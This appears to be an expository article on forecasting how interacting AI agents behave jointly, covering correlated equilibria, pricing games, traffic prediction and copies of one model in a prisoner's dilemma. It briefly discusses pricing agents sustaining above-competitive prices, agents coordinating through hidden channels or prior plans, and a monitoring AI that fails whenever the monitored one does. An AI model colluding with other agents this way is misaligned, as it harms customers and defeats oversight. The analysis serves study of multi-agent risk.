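# Predicting how interacting AI agents behave together from models of each agent

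## What a model of one agent leaves open

Game theory, statistics and machine learning share the problem of predicting how a group of AI agents will behave from models of its members. An AI agent here is any program that observes something of its surroundings and picks actions, such as a pricing algorithm at an online shop, a self-driving car, or a language model that buys and sells for a user. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) complained that developers build and test these systems in isolation although they will soon meet each other. A test in isolation yields a model of how one agent acts. Once several agents share a market or a road, the outcome depends on the combination of their actions, and very different combinations are compatible with the same behaviour of each agent.

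### Games, payoffs and prices

In mathematics, a *game* consists of players, the actions available to each, and a *payoff* to each player for every combination of actions. The payoff is a number that measures how good the outcome is for that player. A *strategy* is a player's complete rule for choosing actions. It may pick a single action or assign probabilities to several, and in a game of many rounds it may depend on what has happened so far.

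A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of statistically independent strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. John Nash proved around 1950 that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one. Many games have several. For example, two drivers who meet on a narrow road are in equilibrium if both keep left or if both keep right, and the payoffs favour neither.

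The game that appears most often in this field is price competition between sellers, or *Bertrand competition*, after the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand, who described it in 1883. Two firms sell the same good, make it at the same constant cost per unit and set their prices simultaneously. Customers buy from the cheaper firm. If both charge the same price above cost, either can gain by charging slightly less and taking the whole market, so in the only Nash equilibrium both charge exactly the unit cost, which is called the *competitive price*. The *monopoly price* is the one a single owner of both firms would choose to maximise their total profit. If the two products differ somewhat, a firm that undercuts its rival wins only some of the rival's customers, and the equilibrium price is above cost but below the monopoly price. The benchmark is then the single-round Nash equilibrium price,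 and any price above it is *supra-competitive*.

A small example with differing products will serve for the rest of the section. Suppose seller 1 sells 12 − 2p₁ + p₂ units when the prices are p₁ and p₂, seller 2's demand is the mirror image, and production costs nothing. If each seller maximises its own profit, both end up at a price of 4. Their total profit is greatest when both charge 6. With only these two prices allowed, the profits are as follows (seller 1's first):

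| | Seller 2 charges 4 (low) | Seller 2 charges 6 (high) |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller 1 charges 4 (low)** | 32, 32 | 40, 24 |
| **Seller 1 charges 6 (high)** | 24, 40 | 36, 36 |

A seller earns more at the low price whether its rival charges the high price (40 rather than 36) or the low one (32 rather than 24). In a single round, the only equilibrium is therefore for both to charge the low price, although both would earn more if both charged the high one. But if the sellers meet repeatedly with no known last round, and care enough about later profits, the prospect of a return to low prices can keep both charging the high price. The repeated game has many equilibria, some with low prices and some with high.

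### Frequencies do not fix joint play

Suppose an analyst knows that each of the two sellers charged the high price on half of the days in a year. Each seller's price frequencies form a *marginal distribution*, which describes how often one agent takes each of its actions, whatever the others do. The *joint distribution* gives the probability of every combination of actions, which in this case is four numbers (both high, both low, and the two mixed cases). If the sellers' choices are statistically independent, the joint distribution is a *product distribution*, and the analyst can calculate each entry by multiplying the marginal probabilities. Both sellers then charge the high price on 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 of days.

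Without independence, the marginals supply only limits. Let the sellers charge the high price with probabilities p and q. Days on which both do so are a subset of the days on which seller 1 does, and also of the days on which seller 2 does, so the probability of "both high" is at most the smaller of p and q. For the lower limit, note that the probability that at least one seller is high equals p + q minus the probability that both are. It cannot exceed 1, so the probability of "both high" is at least p + q − 1, and of course at least 0:

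max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ P(both high) ≤ min(p, q)

For p = q = 0.5, the share of days on which both sellers price high can be anything from 0 to 0.5. It is 0 if they take turns pricing high and 0.5 if they follow the same coin toss. Customers always find a cheap offer in the first case and find none half of the time in the second, although the year of separate records is identical in both.

The range of joint probabilities consistent with the marginals matters most for rare events. Suppose one AI system is installed to catch another's errors, and each fails in one case in a thousand. If their failures are independent, both fail in one case in a million. But the marginals are also consistent with both failing in one case in a thousand, which would make the second system worthless as a safeguard. The amount of missing information also grows quickly with the number of agents. For ten agents with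 two actions each, ten numbers specify the marginals, but the joint distribution needs 1,023.

Observing the agents in pairs is not enough to predict how they behave as a group either. For example, two sellers might each choose a high or low price by tossing their own fair coin, while a third charges the high price exactly when the first two prices match. Any two of the three prices are independent, yet all three are high on a quarter of days, twice as often as if all three were independent, and they are never all low.

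*Multi-Agent Imitation Learning with Copulas* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2021) applies a theorem of Abe Sklar's to modelling agents. By this theorem, any joint distribution splits into its marginals, which describe each variable separately, and a *copula*, which contains only the dependence between the variables, and all of it. Two groups can therefore have the same marginals and different copulas. The paper gives the example of a football team that substitutes one player. The marginal for that position changes, while the dependence between the roles may stay much the same. The paper also shows that the usual shortcut, assuming that agents choose independently in each situation, makes fitting a model of N agents much easier by splitting it into N separate problems, one per agent, but leaves out the copula.

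Traffic forecasting research has measured the errors that arise from combining separate forecasts for each vehicle. Konstantinidis, Dallari Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *From Marginal to Joint Predictions*, describe a typical failure in which two forecasts, each accurate for its own car, can have both cars crossing an intersection at the same moment. *Scene Transformer* (2021) reports that when vehicles interact heavily, most combinations of single-vehicle forecasts make no sense together. Its model trained to forecast all vehicles jointly did better on joint measures of accuracy but worse on measures that score each vehicle separately, so the choice of measure can reverse the ranking of two models. A review of the field, *Recent Advances in Multi-Agent Human Trajectory Prediction* (2025), therefore warns that single-agent scores may hide joint inconsistencies.

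The resulting errors can be modest in practice, though. Konstantinidis and colleagues took separate forecasts for each vehicle, multiplied the confidence scores and kept the six most likely combinations. On a standard set of driving scenes, this crude method had a final position error about 22 per cent above that of the best joint model (2.46 against 2.01). Its predicted vehicles also collided less often than those of the generative joint models, which the researchers had built specifically to produce consistent scenes. A probable reason is that the network takes the map and the recent path of every car as input when it forecasts each vehicle. Much of the dependence between drivers comes from what they have all just seen, so a model with this input already accounts for that part.

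### Three kinds of single-agent model

How much a model of one agent helps predict joint behavior depends on the kind of model. The survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017) covers a wide range of methods, and three kinds matter here.

The simplest model of an agent is a table of *action frequencies*, which might record that seller 1 charges the high price half of the time. Game theorists have used such models since 1951, when George Brown proposed "fictitious play", a procedure in which each player treats the frequencies of the other's past actions as the other's strategy. Albrecht and Stone remark that a single distribution cannot represent an agent whose behaviour depends in a complicated way on what has happened before.

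A *response function* gives the probability that an agent takes an action, given what it is shown. One line of such a function might be "charges high with probability 0.9 if both sellers charged high yesterday." Unlike a bare frequency, a response function can be applied when the agent has not yet met these particular partners, but estimating it can take a lot of data. If an agent's choice depends on the last n observations, and each observation can take m values, Albrecht and Stone count up to mⁿ separate distributions to estimate. Two sellers with two prices have four possible outcomes a day, so a memory of five days means 1,024 distributions. Modellers therefore turn to more compact forms, such as decision trees or neural networks.

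The remaining kind of model describes an agent by its *objective, with a guarantee about how well the agent pursues it*. Albrecht and Stone discuss methods that infer a payoff function from observed actions, on the assumption that the agent maximises it. The main guarantees weaker than perfect maximisation are bounds on *regret*, the profit that a learning algorithm forgoes compared with a simple alternative, such as always charging the best single price. Models of this kind need little or no record of past play and can remain valid when circumstances change, because an agent that pursues profit will still pursue it when its rival changes. But an objective rarely determines a single action. In the table above, a seller that maximises profit charges the low price if there is one round and may charge either price if there are many.

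### When composition is exact

A *composed prediction* is a forecast of joint behaviour that an analyst makes by letting fitted models of single agents interact, in simulation or in equations. If the models are response functions, the analyst starts from an initial history, computes each agent's action probabilities from it, and draws an action for each agent separately. The analyst then applies the rules of the interaction to work out the result, such as how much each seller sells at these prices or where each car is now, adds it to the history, and repeats the process. Many runs give a joint distribution over whole sequences of events.

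The forecast is exact under a condition that one can state precisely. Each agent must act only on inputs that the record contains, plus private randomness that is independent of everyone else's. Then, for any history H,

P(a₁, …, aₙ | H) = P(a₁ | H) × … × P(aₙ | H)

and if the fitted probabilities on the right are correct, and the analyst knows the rules that turn actions into the next history, the simulated joint distribution is the true one. Willis and Leibo (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, came close to meeting this condition by construction. They had language models write out a strategy for a repeated game and translate it into program code, which the researchers could then evaluate exhaustively over the possible histories of opponents' play. A program of that sort has no inputs beyond those in its code. The model that wrote it, left to play for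 itself, might have.

In the formula, the agents' actions are independent *given the history*. Albrecht and Stone stress that this does not mean the agents ignore each other. Their actions can be strongly correlated over time. Suppose each of the two sellers looks at yesterday's prices. If both were high, each charges high today with probability 0.9; if both were low, with probability 0.1; if they differed, with probability 0.5. Once yesterday's prices are known, today's two choices are independent. Over the long run, each seller charges high on half of the days, and both charge high on about 37 per cent of days. Composing the response functions gives this figure, whereas multiplying the two long-run frequencies, as if they were independent, wrongly gives 25 per cent.

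Experiments with language models have produced a more extreme version of the same mechanism. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, asked large populations of agents to recommend unfamiliar songs, with or without a running count of earlier recommendations. When agents could see the count, runaway cascades made some songs extremely popular, increasingly out of line with their intrinsic appeal. The public count is enough to cause this, without any secret agreement between agents.

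The independence condition is also more demanding when agents choose afresh less often. The rules of *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (2023), a competition for traffic simulators, require an entry to treat the automated vehicle and the rest of the scene as independent given the shared past, and to observe the updated scene ten times a second. Independence over a tenth of a second is a mild assumption, because a driver can hardly react to another in that time, but over six seconds of driving it is a strong one.

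If the condition fails, or the fitted probabilities are somewhat off, the resulting error splits neatly in two. Itkin (2026), in *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies*, sets out the relevant identities, which are standard in probability theory. Let D be the relative entropy between the true distribution over whole courses of events and the composed one, a measure of distance that is zero only if they agree. Then

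D = sum over rounds of the expected value of [ TC + D₁ + … + Dₙ ]

Here Dᵢ is the error of agent i's own model in that round, and TC, the *total correlation*, is the dependence between the agents that remains after conditioning on the history. For two sellers who follow the same hidden coin, every Dᵢ can be zero while TC is 0.69 in every round, and improving the individual models does not change TC.

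D also limits the error of any forecast about the group. If a quantity can vary over a range R, its predicted average is off by at most R × √(D/2). This limit is loose because D adds up errors over all agents and rounds. Itkin analysed recorded groups of 32 language-model agents over eight rounds. With that many agents and rounds, an error of only 0.001 per agent and round would make D 0.256, even with no leftover correlation. The predicted share of agents who hold an opinion could then be wrong by up to 0.36, though the actual error may be far smaller. Itkin concludes that accurate predictions of individual decisions do not guarantee an accurate group forecast, which has to be tested directly.

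### How the condition fails

The most common problem is that the record omits an input that influences the agent. Albrecht and Stone warn that predictions can become very unreliable when the modeller doesn't know the relevant factors and can't reconstruct them from the history. In many settings, agents act on private observations, as poker players do on their own cards. The same problem applies to language models, whose response functions a researcher can measure by repeated prompting. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) describe anything in an agent's prompt that the measurement leaves out as a potential source of error.

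When agents share an input that the analyst's models leave out, the joint prediction can be wrong even if each model is correct on its own. Suppose both sellers subscribe to the same demand forecast, which is favourable on half of all days, and both charge the high price on exactly those days. An analyst who does not know about the forecast, and finds no pattern in past prices, will fit two correct frequencies of 0.5 and predict "both high" on a quarter of days, when it actually happens on half. If the analyst adds the forecast to the record, the composed prediction is exact again, so whether agents count as independent depends partly on what the analyst has recorded. A hidden channel between the agents, or a plan they agreed on beforehand, causes the same error. Copies of one AI model may also fail on the same inputs without any communication, and Hammond and colleagues list such correlated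 failures among the risks of systems with many agents. Agents can also follow a common signal because each of them does best by following it, as in *correlated equilibrium*, the subject of the next section.

Learning during the interaction causes a different difficulty, because a fitted response function describes the agent as it was when the data were collected. If the agent and its rivals keep adjusting to each other, the agent's response function changes during the forecast period. The condition still holds in principle, because a learning rule is itself a response to the whole history, and an analyst who knows the rule can simulate it. But an analyst who has only recorded actions must use a single history to estimate both how the agent behaves and how that behaviour changes.

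Finally, agents may reach situations together in which nobody has observed them. If a seller's rivals always charged the low price, the data don't show how it responds to a high one, but two such sellers may face high prices within a few rounds of being paired. Simulation makes this worse because, after the first step, a fitted model runs on histories it generated itself. An early mistake leads to situations absent from the data, where another mistake is more likely. In tests of language-model societies, Itkin therefore scores each fitted model twice, on recorded decisions and on trajectories it generates itself.

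### What form a prediction can take

A forecast of joint play can be a *point* prediction or a *distribution*. For the two sellers, "both will charge the low price" is a point prediction, and a distribution gives a probability for each of the four price combinations. Response functions yield a distribution when the condition for exact composition holds. In a case like the song experiment, a distribution is the best possible forecast, because the population could have made any of several songs the most popular.

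Weaker knowledge of the agents supports weaker forms of prediction. Knowing only how often each agent takes each action gives a *set*, which contains all joint distributions with those marginals. Equilibrium concepts also produce sets, since most games have many equilibria. An objective with a guarantee typically gives a set too, or a *bound* on some quantity of interest, such as a ceiling on the average price. For many purposes a bound is enough. A regulator who wants to know whether customers will overpay doesn't need the exact sequence of prices. But a set or a bound fails only when play falls outside it, so its success means little until one knows how much it excluded. For example, if two sellers each set a high price on half of all days, the forecast that both prices will be high on between none and half of all days cannot fail.

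## Equilibrium concepts for joint play

Many joint distributions are consistent with the same marginal distributions. An *equilibrium concept* excludes some of them by requiring that no agent could do better by changing only its own behaviour. Nash equilibrium also requires the agents to act independently, which rules out groups whose members react to related information, like the two sellers with the same demand forecast. In 1974 the mathematician Robert Aumann proposed *correlated equilibrium*, which drops this requirement. A chance device draws a combination of actions from a known joint distribution and privately recommends to each agent its own part of the combination. No agent gains by disobeying its recommendation after seeing it. The device can be real or a way of describing agents that happen to observe related things.

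### The game of Chicken

Two drivers approach a gap that is wide enough for one car. Each can dare (drive on) or yield. The payoffs are as follows, driver 1's first:

| | Driver 2 dares | Driver 2 yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver 1 dares** | 0, 0 | 7, 2 |
| **Driver 1 yields** | 2, 7 | 6, 6 |

A driver does better to dare if the other yields (7 rather than 6) and to yield if the other dares (2 rather than 0). So in two of the Nash equilibria, one driver dares and the other yields. In the third, both randomise. If driver 2 dares with probability x, driver 1 earns 7(1 − x) on average by daring and 2x + 6(1 − x) = 6 − 4x by yielding. Driver 1 is willing to randomise only if these are equal, which happens at x = 1/3. The same holds for driver 2, so both dare a third of the time and earn 14/3 (about 4.67) on average. Because they randomise independently, they crash with probability 1/9.

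Now suppose a device picks one of the three crash-free outcomes, each with probability 1/3, and shows each driver only that driver's own action. Each driver still dares a third of the time, so the marginals are the same as in the mixed equilibrium. But the drivers never crash, and each earns (7 + 2 + 6)/3 = 5 on average.

Each driver's decision to obey depends on what they can infer from their recommendation. A driver who sees "dare" knows that the other saw "yield", since the device never picks the crash. Obeying gives 7 and disobeying gives 6. A driver who sees "yield" knows only that the other is equally likely to have seen "dare" or "yield". Obeying gives (2 + 6)/2 = 4 on average, and disobeying gives (0 + 7)/2 = 3.5. The game is symmetric, so neither driver gains by disobeying, and the distribution is a correlated equilibrium. Aumann (1987) uses the same game in *Correlated Equilibrium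 as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* and notes that no averaging of Nash equilibria gives each driver 5. The two drivers' payoffs add up to 10 in the correlated equilibrium, compared with 9 in the first two equilibria and 28/3 in the mixed one.

An even better device exists. Let a be the probability of a crash, b the probability of each outcome in which one driver dares, and c the probability that both yield, so that a + 2b + c = 1. Obedience requires

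- on seeing "dare": 7b ≥ 2a + 6b, which means b ≥ 2a
- on seeing "yield": 2b + 6c ≥ 7c, which means 2b ≥ c

Each driver earns 9b + 6c on average. Substituting c = 1 − a − 2b turns this into 6 − 6a − 3b and the condition on "yield" into b ≥ (1 − a)/4, so each driver earns at most 5.25 × (1 − a). The maximum is 5.25, reached with no crashes (a = 0), b = 1/4 and c = 1/2. Asymmetric equilibria cannot have a higher total, because averaging one with its mirror image gives a symmetric equilibrium with the same total.

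An analyst can use the same inequalities to bound the crash rate. If each driver dares a third of the time, the marginals alone allow any crash rate from 0 to 1/3. Since b = 1/3 − a in that case, the condition b ≥ 2a limits the crash rate to 1/9 in any correlated equilibrium. If the analyst does not know the marginals, the limit is 1/5, because b ≥ 2a implies 5a ≤ a + 2b ≤ 1. At this limit the drivers earn only 3.6 each, less than in any symmetric Nash equilibrium. A correlating device can therefore make everyone worse off even though each player does best by obeying it.

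### The general definition

For any number of players, let p(a) be the probability that the device draws the combination of actions a. Write aᵢ for player i's part of it, a₋ᵢ for the actions of all the others, and uᵢ for player i's payoff. Then p is a correlated equilibrium if, for every player i, every action aᵢ and every alternative a′ᵢ,

Σ p(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) × [uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(a′ᵢ, a₋ᵢ)] ≥ 0

where the sum runs over all combinations a₋ᵢ. Dividing the left side by the total probability of the recommendation aᵢ would give the average gain from obeying it. The definition leaves this step out because it cannot change the sign, and without it every condition is linear in the unknown probabilities.

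Because the inequalities are linear, any weighted average of two distributions that satisfy them also satisfies them, so the set of correlated equilibria is *convex*. Linearity also lets an analyst who knows the payoffs use *linear programming*, a standard and fast method, to compute the highest and lowest values that any average over outcomes, such as a crash rate or a mean price, can take in a correlated equilibrium. These bounds hold whichever correlated equilibrium the agents play. Nash equilibria are harder to analyze, because independence makes the conditions involve products of unknown probabilities. Every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, and every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium in which a player's recommendation reveals nothing about the others', so every finite game has at least one correlated equilibrium.

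Correlated equilibria are hard to compute for many agents because n agents with m actions each give mⁿ unknown probabilities. Im, Fridovich-Keil and Topcu (2026), in *Scalable Coordination with Chance-Constrained Correlated Equilibria via Reduced-Rank Structure*, simulated an airport where a coordinator recommends which aircraft should leave the gate and five airlines decide whether to comply. The coordinator has four minutes for each round of recommendations, and solving the full program exceeded this limit once nine aircraft were eligible. Their shortcut considers only mixtures of Nash equilibria in which nobody randomises. It stayed well within the limit with up to 14 aircraft, but produced somewhat longer delays. In Chicken, the same shortcut would find only mixtures of the two outcomes with one daring driver, worth 4.5 to each driver on average, and would miss the equilibria worth 5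 and 5.25.

Errors in the payoffs are also a problem. Im and colleagues require each inequality to hold with some margin, so that airlines will probably still comply even if the coordinator has misjudged their costs. A larger margin makes obedience more reliable but leaves fewer equilibria to choose from. In Chicken, a driver loses at least 0.5 by disobeying the device worth 5, but under the device worth 5.25, a driver who sees "yield" earns 14/3 whether or not they obey. If daring past a yielding driver were worth 7.1 rather than 7, that driver would disobey. The best and worst cases that linear programming finds always lie on the edge of the set, where at least one condition holds with no margin, so analysts should consider how precise their payoff estimates are when interpreting these bounds.

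### Aumann's argument from rationality

In Aumann's original definition, players could observe any signals related to the device and respond with any action. Aumann showed in 1987 that a device that only recommends an action to each player produces the same set of joint distributions. If an action is the best response to each of several signals, it is also best for a player who knows only that one of those signals occurred. An analyst can therefore check recorded actions against the inequalities without knowing what the agents saw.

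In the 1987 paper, Aumann also argues that no device is necessary. He describes uncertainty by a set of possible *states of the world*, each specifying everything relevant, including every player's action. Each player knows at least its own action in the true state. Aumann assumes that all players start with the same probabilities for the states, the *common prior*, and that in every state each player picks the action with the highest expected payoff given what it knows. He proves that the resulting distribution of actions is a correlated equilibrium.

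The proof starts with all the states in which player i picks action aᵢ. These states may fall into several groups that the player can tell apart, and within each group aᵢ is at least as good as any alternative. Averaging over the groups with the prior probabilities shows that aᵢ is also at least as good for someone who knows only that i picked aᵢ, which is the obedience inequality. The converse also holds, since one can read any correlated equilibrium as a description of what rational players know. The players need not randomize, because the probabilities express what an outside observer, such as a forecaster, does not know about them.

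The theorem is of limited use for forecasting, though, because it describes the probabilities in the players' prior. Recorded frequencies will form a correlated equilibrium only if that prior is accurate.

The most disputed premise is that the players share a prior. Aumann admits that it is the only part of the model that does not follow from the Bayesian approach, in which every agent assigns probabilities to whatever it is uncertain about. The defence is that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities. In the abstract of *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, Aumann counts even upbringing and genetic makeup as information. Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, calls the assumption controversial. One reason for doubt is that this broad reading of "information"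 makes the assumption almost impossible to test, because two people, or two AI systems from different companies, never went through a stage at which they had no information and the same beliefs.

Without a common prior, rational players still reach a *subjective* correlated equilibrium, in which each player does best by following its recommended action, given its own probabilities. A proof in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Common Knowledge* shows separately that rationality in every state gives a correlated equilibrium and that a common prior makes it objective. The subjective version predicts very little. Aumann gives a zero-sum game in which sound play by both players gives the first 1 and the second −1, yet in one subjective correlated equilibrium each expects to win 3 from the other. Any two-player game without weakly dominated actions (actions that another action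 always matches and sometimes beats) even has a subjective equilibrium in which both players consider every outcome possible.

### Coarse correlated equilibrium

A weaker concept gives players less opportunity to deviate. In a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, each player must choose before seeing its recommendation. It can either agree to follow whatever the device recommends or commit to one fixed action. The distribution p qualifies if, for every player i and every fixed action a′ᵢ,

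Σ p(a) × [uᵢ(a) − uᵢ(a′ᵢ, a₋ᵢ)] ≥ 0

where the sum now runs over all combinations a. Adding up the obedience inequalities for every recommendation gives this condition, so every correlated equilibrium is also a coarse one.

A coarse correlated equilibrium need not be a correlated equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, let a win score 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, and suppose a device recommends rock-rock, paper-paper or scissors-scissors with probability 1/3 each. Players who follow the recommendations always tie and score 0. A player who instead commits to rock in advance meets rock, paper and scissors equally often, and so also averages 0. The same holds for committing to paper or scissors, so the distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium. It is not a correlated equilibrium, because a player who sees the recommendation "rock" knows that the other will play rock too and can win by playing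 paper. In the game's only correlated equilibrium, both players randomise evenly and independently. Each player uses each action a third of the time in both distributions, so the marginals alone cannot distinguish them.

With only two actions per player, correlated and coarse correlated equilibria coincide. In Chicken, committing to dare changes a driver's action only when the device would have recommended yielding, so it has the same effect as disobeying that recommendation. With more actions, the set of coarse correlated equilibria can be much larger and include behaviour that a player would abandon after seeing its own recommendation. The coarse set still matters because many simple learning algorithms are only guaranteed to reach this larger set, as the next section explains.

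### Agents who know different things

So far the players have known all the payoffs, but often an agent knows something important that the others don't, such as how urgently it needs to pass. Françoise Forges and Roger Myerson developed the concept of *communication equilibrium* for such cases in the 1980s. Each player first reports its private information to a mediator. The mediator then draws a combination of actions, with probabilities that depend on the reports, and recommends to each player its own action. In equilibrium, no player can gain by lying, by disobeying, or by lying to get a more revealing recommendation and then disobeying it. The need for honesty can rule out desirable outcomes. For example, a mediator at a crossing can't always let the more urgent driver go first, because every driver would then claim to be urgent.

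*Bayes correlated equilibrium*, which Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris introduced in 2016, removes the honesty requirement by assuming that the mediator already knows the state of the world θ. Let ψ(θ) be the probability of each state and σ(a | θ) the probability that the mediator recommends the combination a in that state. If the players have no information of their own, the condition is

Σ ψ(θ) × σ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ | θ) × [uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ, θ) − uᵢ(a′ᵢ, a₋ᵢ, θ)] ≥ 0

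where the sum runs over all states and all actions of the others. If the players do know something, the condition must hold for each thing that a player might know.

Bayes correlated equilibrium uses an all-knowing mediator because the concept is meant for an analyst who does not know what the agents observe. The set of these equilibria contains every joint distribution that rational agents could produce, whatever further signals they receive. Suppose demand is strong or weak with equal probability, and a seller earns 1 if its price suits demand and 0 otherwise. The seller might have no forecast, a perfect one or anything between, so the analyst can conclude only that the price suits demand at least half of the time. If there are two such sellers and their profits don't depend on each other, the analyst cannot tell whether they make their mistakes on the same days.

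### Correlation without an installed device

Real markets and roads rarely have a mediator who draws a combination of actions and privately recommends to each agent its own action. The agents need some other source of correlation, and that source limits which equilibria they can reach.

Public signals such as news reports or traffic lights are the most obvious source of correlation, but they can produce only mixtures of Nash equilibria. Once everyone has seen the same signal, nobody has further information about what the others will do, so their choices are independent and must form a Nash equilibrium. In Chicken, a traffic light that lets each driver go half of the time prevents all crashes and gives each driver 4.5. The mixed equilibrium gives slightly more, 4.67, because it sometimes leads both drivers to yield, which the light never does. To get 5 each, the drivers need private signals,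 because a driver who was told to yield and knew that the other would yield too would dare instead.

Past play can take the place of a correlation device. If all agents see everything that happens, their shared history works as a public signal. If they see different parts of it, their private histories are correlated, as a device's private recommendations are. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) formally treats these histories as a device's messages, following work by Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer in the 1990s. However, nobody designed this device, and it need not select a good equilibrium.

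Agents may also act alike because they learned from the same source. Aumann imagines two players who went to the same business school and a third who doesn't know what the school teaches. The third player expects the other two to act similarly but can't guess how. A three-player game from Aumann's 1974 paper, simplified here by leaving out some smaller payoffs, shows how much this can matter. Players 1 and 2 each choose A or B. Player 3 can choose a safe option, which gives everyone 2 if players 1 and 2 match, or bet on "both A" or "both B". A correct bet gives player 3 a payoff of 3 and the others nothing. If players 1 and 2 always match and player 3 thinks A and B are equally likely, a bet gives player 3 only 1.5 on average, so player 3 chooses the safe option. Everyone then gets 2, while no Nash equilibrium gives any player more than 1. This works only if player 3 doesn't know what the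 others learned, since otherwise player 3 would bet.

However, shared training does not guarantee an equilibrium. Suppose two copies of one AI model play Chicken and receive identical inputs, and both dare on a third of the inputs and yield on the rest. The marginals are again 1/3, but the copies crash a third of the time, which is the highest rate these marginals allow and three times the limit for correlated equilibria with the same marginals. A copy that is about to yield could infer that the other will yield as well, and earn 7 instead of 6 by daring. If neither copy reasons this way, an analyst who relies on the inequalities will underestimate the crash rate. The inequalities apply to agents that respond well to what their own action reveals about the others, and correlated behavior alone is not evidence that agents do so.

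### Copies in a one-shot dilemma

No correlating device can make rational players choose an action that is worse for them whatever the others do. In the sellers' table from the previous section, a seller who charges the high price gives up 4 if the rival's price is high and 8 if it is low. The condition for obeying a recommendation to charge the high price is therefore

−4 × P(both high) − 8 × P(own price high, rival's low) ≥ 0

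which holds only if both probabilities are zero. A game with this structure is a *prisoner's dilemma*: each player does better by *defecting* (here, charging the low price), but both would do better if both *cooperated*. In a single round, defection by both is the only correlated equilibrium, even if the players are two copies of one program.

Some philosophers and AI researchers find this conclusion odd for exact copies, because a copy that cooperates can be sure that the other cooperates too. Meulemans and colleagues developed the *embedded equilibrium* to capture this reasoning. They use payoffs of 2 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 3 for a lone defector whose partner gets 0. An ordinary agent holds its beliefs about the partner fixed when it compares its actions. An *embedded* agent has a model of the world that includes itself, so its own choice is evidence about what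 similar agents do. It values action a at

V(a) = Σ q(b | a) × u(a, b)

where q(b | a) is the probability that the partner plays b, given that the agent itself plays a. If a copy is certain to match, cooperating is worth 2 and defecting is worth 1. Certainty isn't necessary. If the partner matches with probability s, whatever the agent does, cooperating is worth 2s and defecting is worth s + 3(1 − s) = 3 − 2s, so the agent cooperates if s is at least 3/4.

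If an agent is certain to cooperate, "the probability of b, given that it defects" is undefined. Meulemans and colleagues fill such gaps in the definition with a *dependency distribution*, known to all agents, that specifies how their behaviour is related. For the copies, it could put probability 1 − ε on joint cooperation and ε on joint defection, with ε shrinking towards zero. In an embedded equilibrium, each agent's strategy is a best response under the resulting probabilities. In a correlated equilibrium, by contrast, an agent that considers disobeying assumes that the others' behaviour will stay the same.

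Agents could also learn that they are copies. In one of the paper's examples, two identical agents play many rounds but care only about the current one. Each begins with probability α that the other is a copy. Otherwise it assumes that the other's strategy is an independent draw from the same pool. Let m be the probability that a strategy from the pool would defect in all the rounds so far, against a partner who does the same. After an unbroken run of joint defection, the probability of being copies is

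α / (α + (1 − α) × m)

because a coincidence between two independent strategies is less likely than one strategy appearing twice. Once this exceeds 1/2, both agents switch to cooperation and stay with it. If strategies that always defect make up a tenth of the pool, any α above about 0.09 is eventually enough. With a smaller α, the agents defect forever.

These results rest on strong assumptions. The agents' hypotheses must include the true description of the world, and the agents must all start with the same beliefs if they are to approach an embedded equilibrium. The paper uses Occam's razor to justify a high α, since the description of a world with two identical agents is roughly half as long as that of a world with two different agents of similar complexity. The paper doesn't establish that existing AI systems reason this way.

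The main objection comes from *causal decision theory*, which evaluates an action by its effects. One copy's choice does not cause the other's, and defecting earns 1 more whatever the other does, so the embedded agent seems to mistake evidence about the other's choice for influence over it. Meulemans and colleagues reply that holding the other's behaviour fixed is itself an assumption, and a wrong one for copies. They acknowledge that the distinction is subtle. In a variant of their example, an ordinary agent also learns to cooperate, but only because it comes to believe, falsely, that its action causes its partner's.

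A forecaster can leave this dispute aside and ask how the agents actually reason. The prediction depends heavily on the answer, because every Nash equilibrium, including joint defection, is an embedded equilibrium for some dependency distribution. A forecaster can therefore use the concept to predict cooperation only after finding out how similar the agents think they are. Meulemans and colleagues prove that if each agent may have its own beliefs and is also uncertain about the rewards, any set of deterministic strategies is a subjective embedded equilibrium, so that version excludes hardly anything.

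### Experiments with private recommendations

Cason and Sharma (2006), in *Recommended Play and Correlated Equilibria*, tested whether people playing the hawk-dove game, another name for Chicken, would follow private recommendations drawn from a correlated equilibrium with payoffs beyond any mixture of Nash equilibria. Subjects were reluctant to follow certain recommendations when playing each other, but followed them when playing robots that always obeyed. Subjects might have treated robots differently because nobody loses money when a robot does badly, so the experimenters added a condition in which other people received the robots' earnings. Subjects still followed the recommendations. Cason and Sharma conclude that subjects had been reluctant because they were unsure what the others expected and would do, rather than because they cared about the others' payoffs.

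Under the device worth 5 in the example above, a driver who sees "dare" should obey only if the other driver, who saw "yield", disobeys less than a third of the time. A driver who sees "yield" should obey only if the other driver would disobey "dare" less than a third of the time, assuming the other always obeys "yield". Under the device worth 5.25, a driver who sees "yield" has a reason to disobey if there is any doubt that the other will dare when told to.

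In *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad*, Duffy and Feltovich (2010) varied the device that gave subjects private recommendations in Chicken. Subjects knew the distribution from which the recommendations were drawn. In one treatment, this distribution was a correlated equilibrium that paid more than any symmetric payoff from randomizing among Nash equilibria. Other treatments used less attractive distributions. Subjects followed recommendations only if these came from a correlated equilibrium that paid more than the available Nash equilibria. Without recommendations, play was very close to the mixed Nash equilibrium. Obedience is therefore too weak a test on its own, at least for people, who also consider whether the device is worth following. Players can always ignore a device and play a Nash equilibrium instead. As *Coordination via correlation* points out, a device adds equilibria to those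 the game already had, which makes it harder for players to settle on one.

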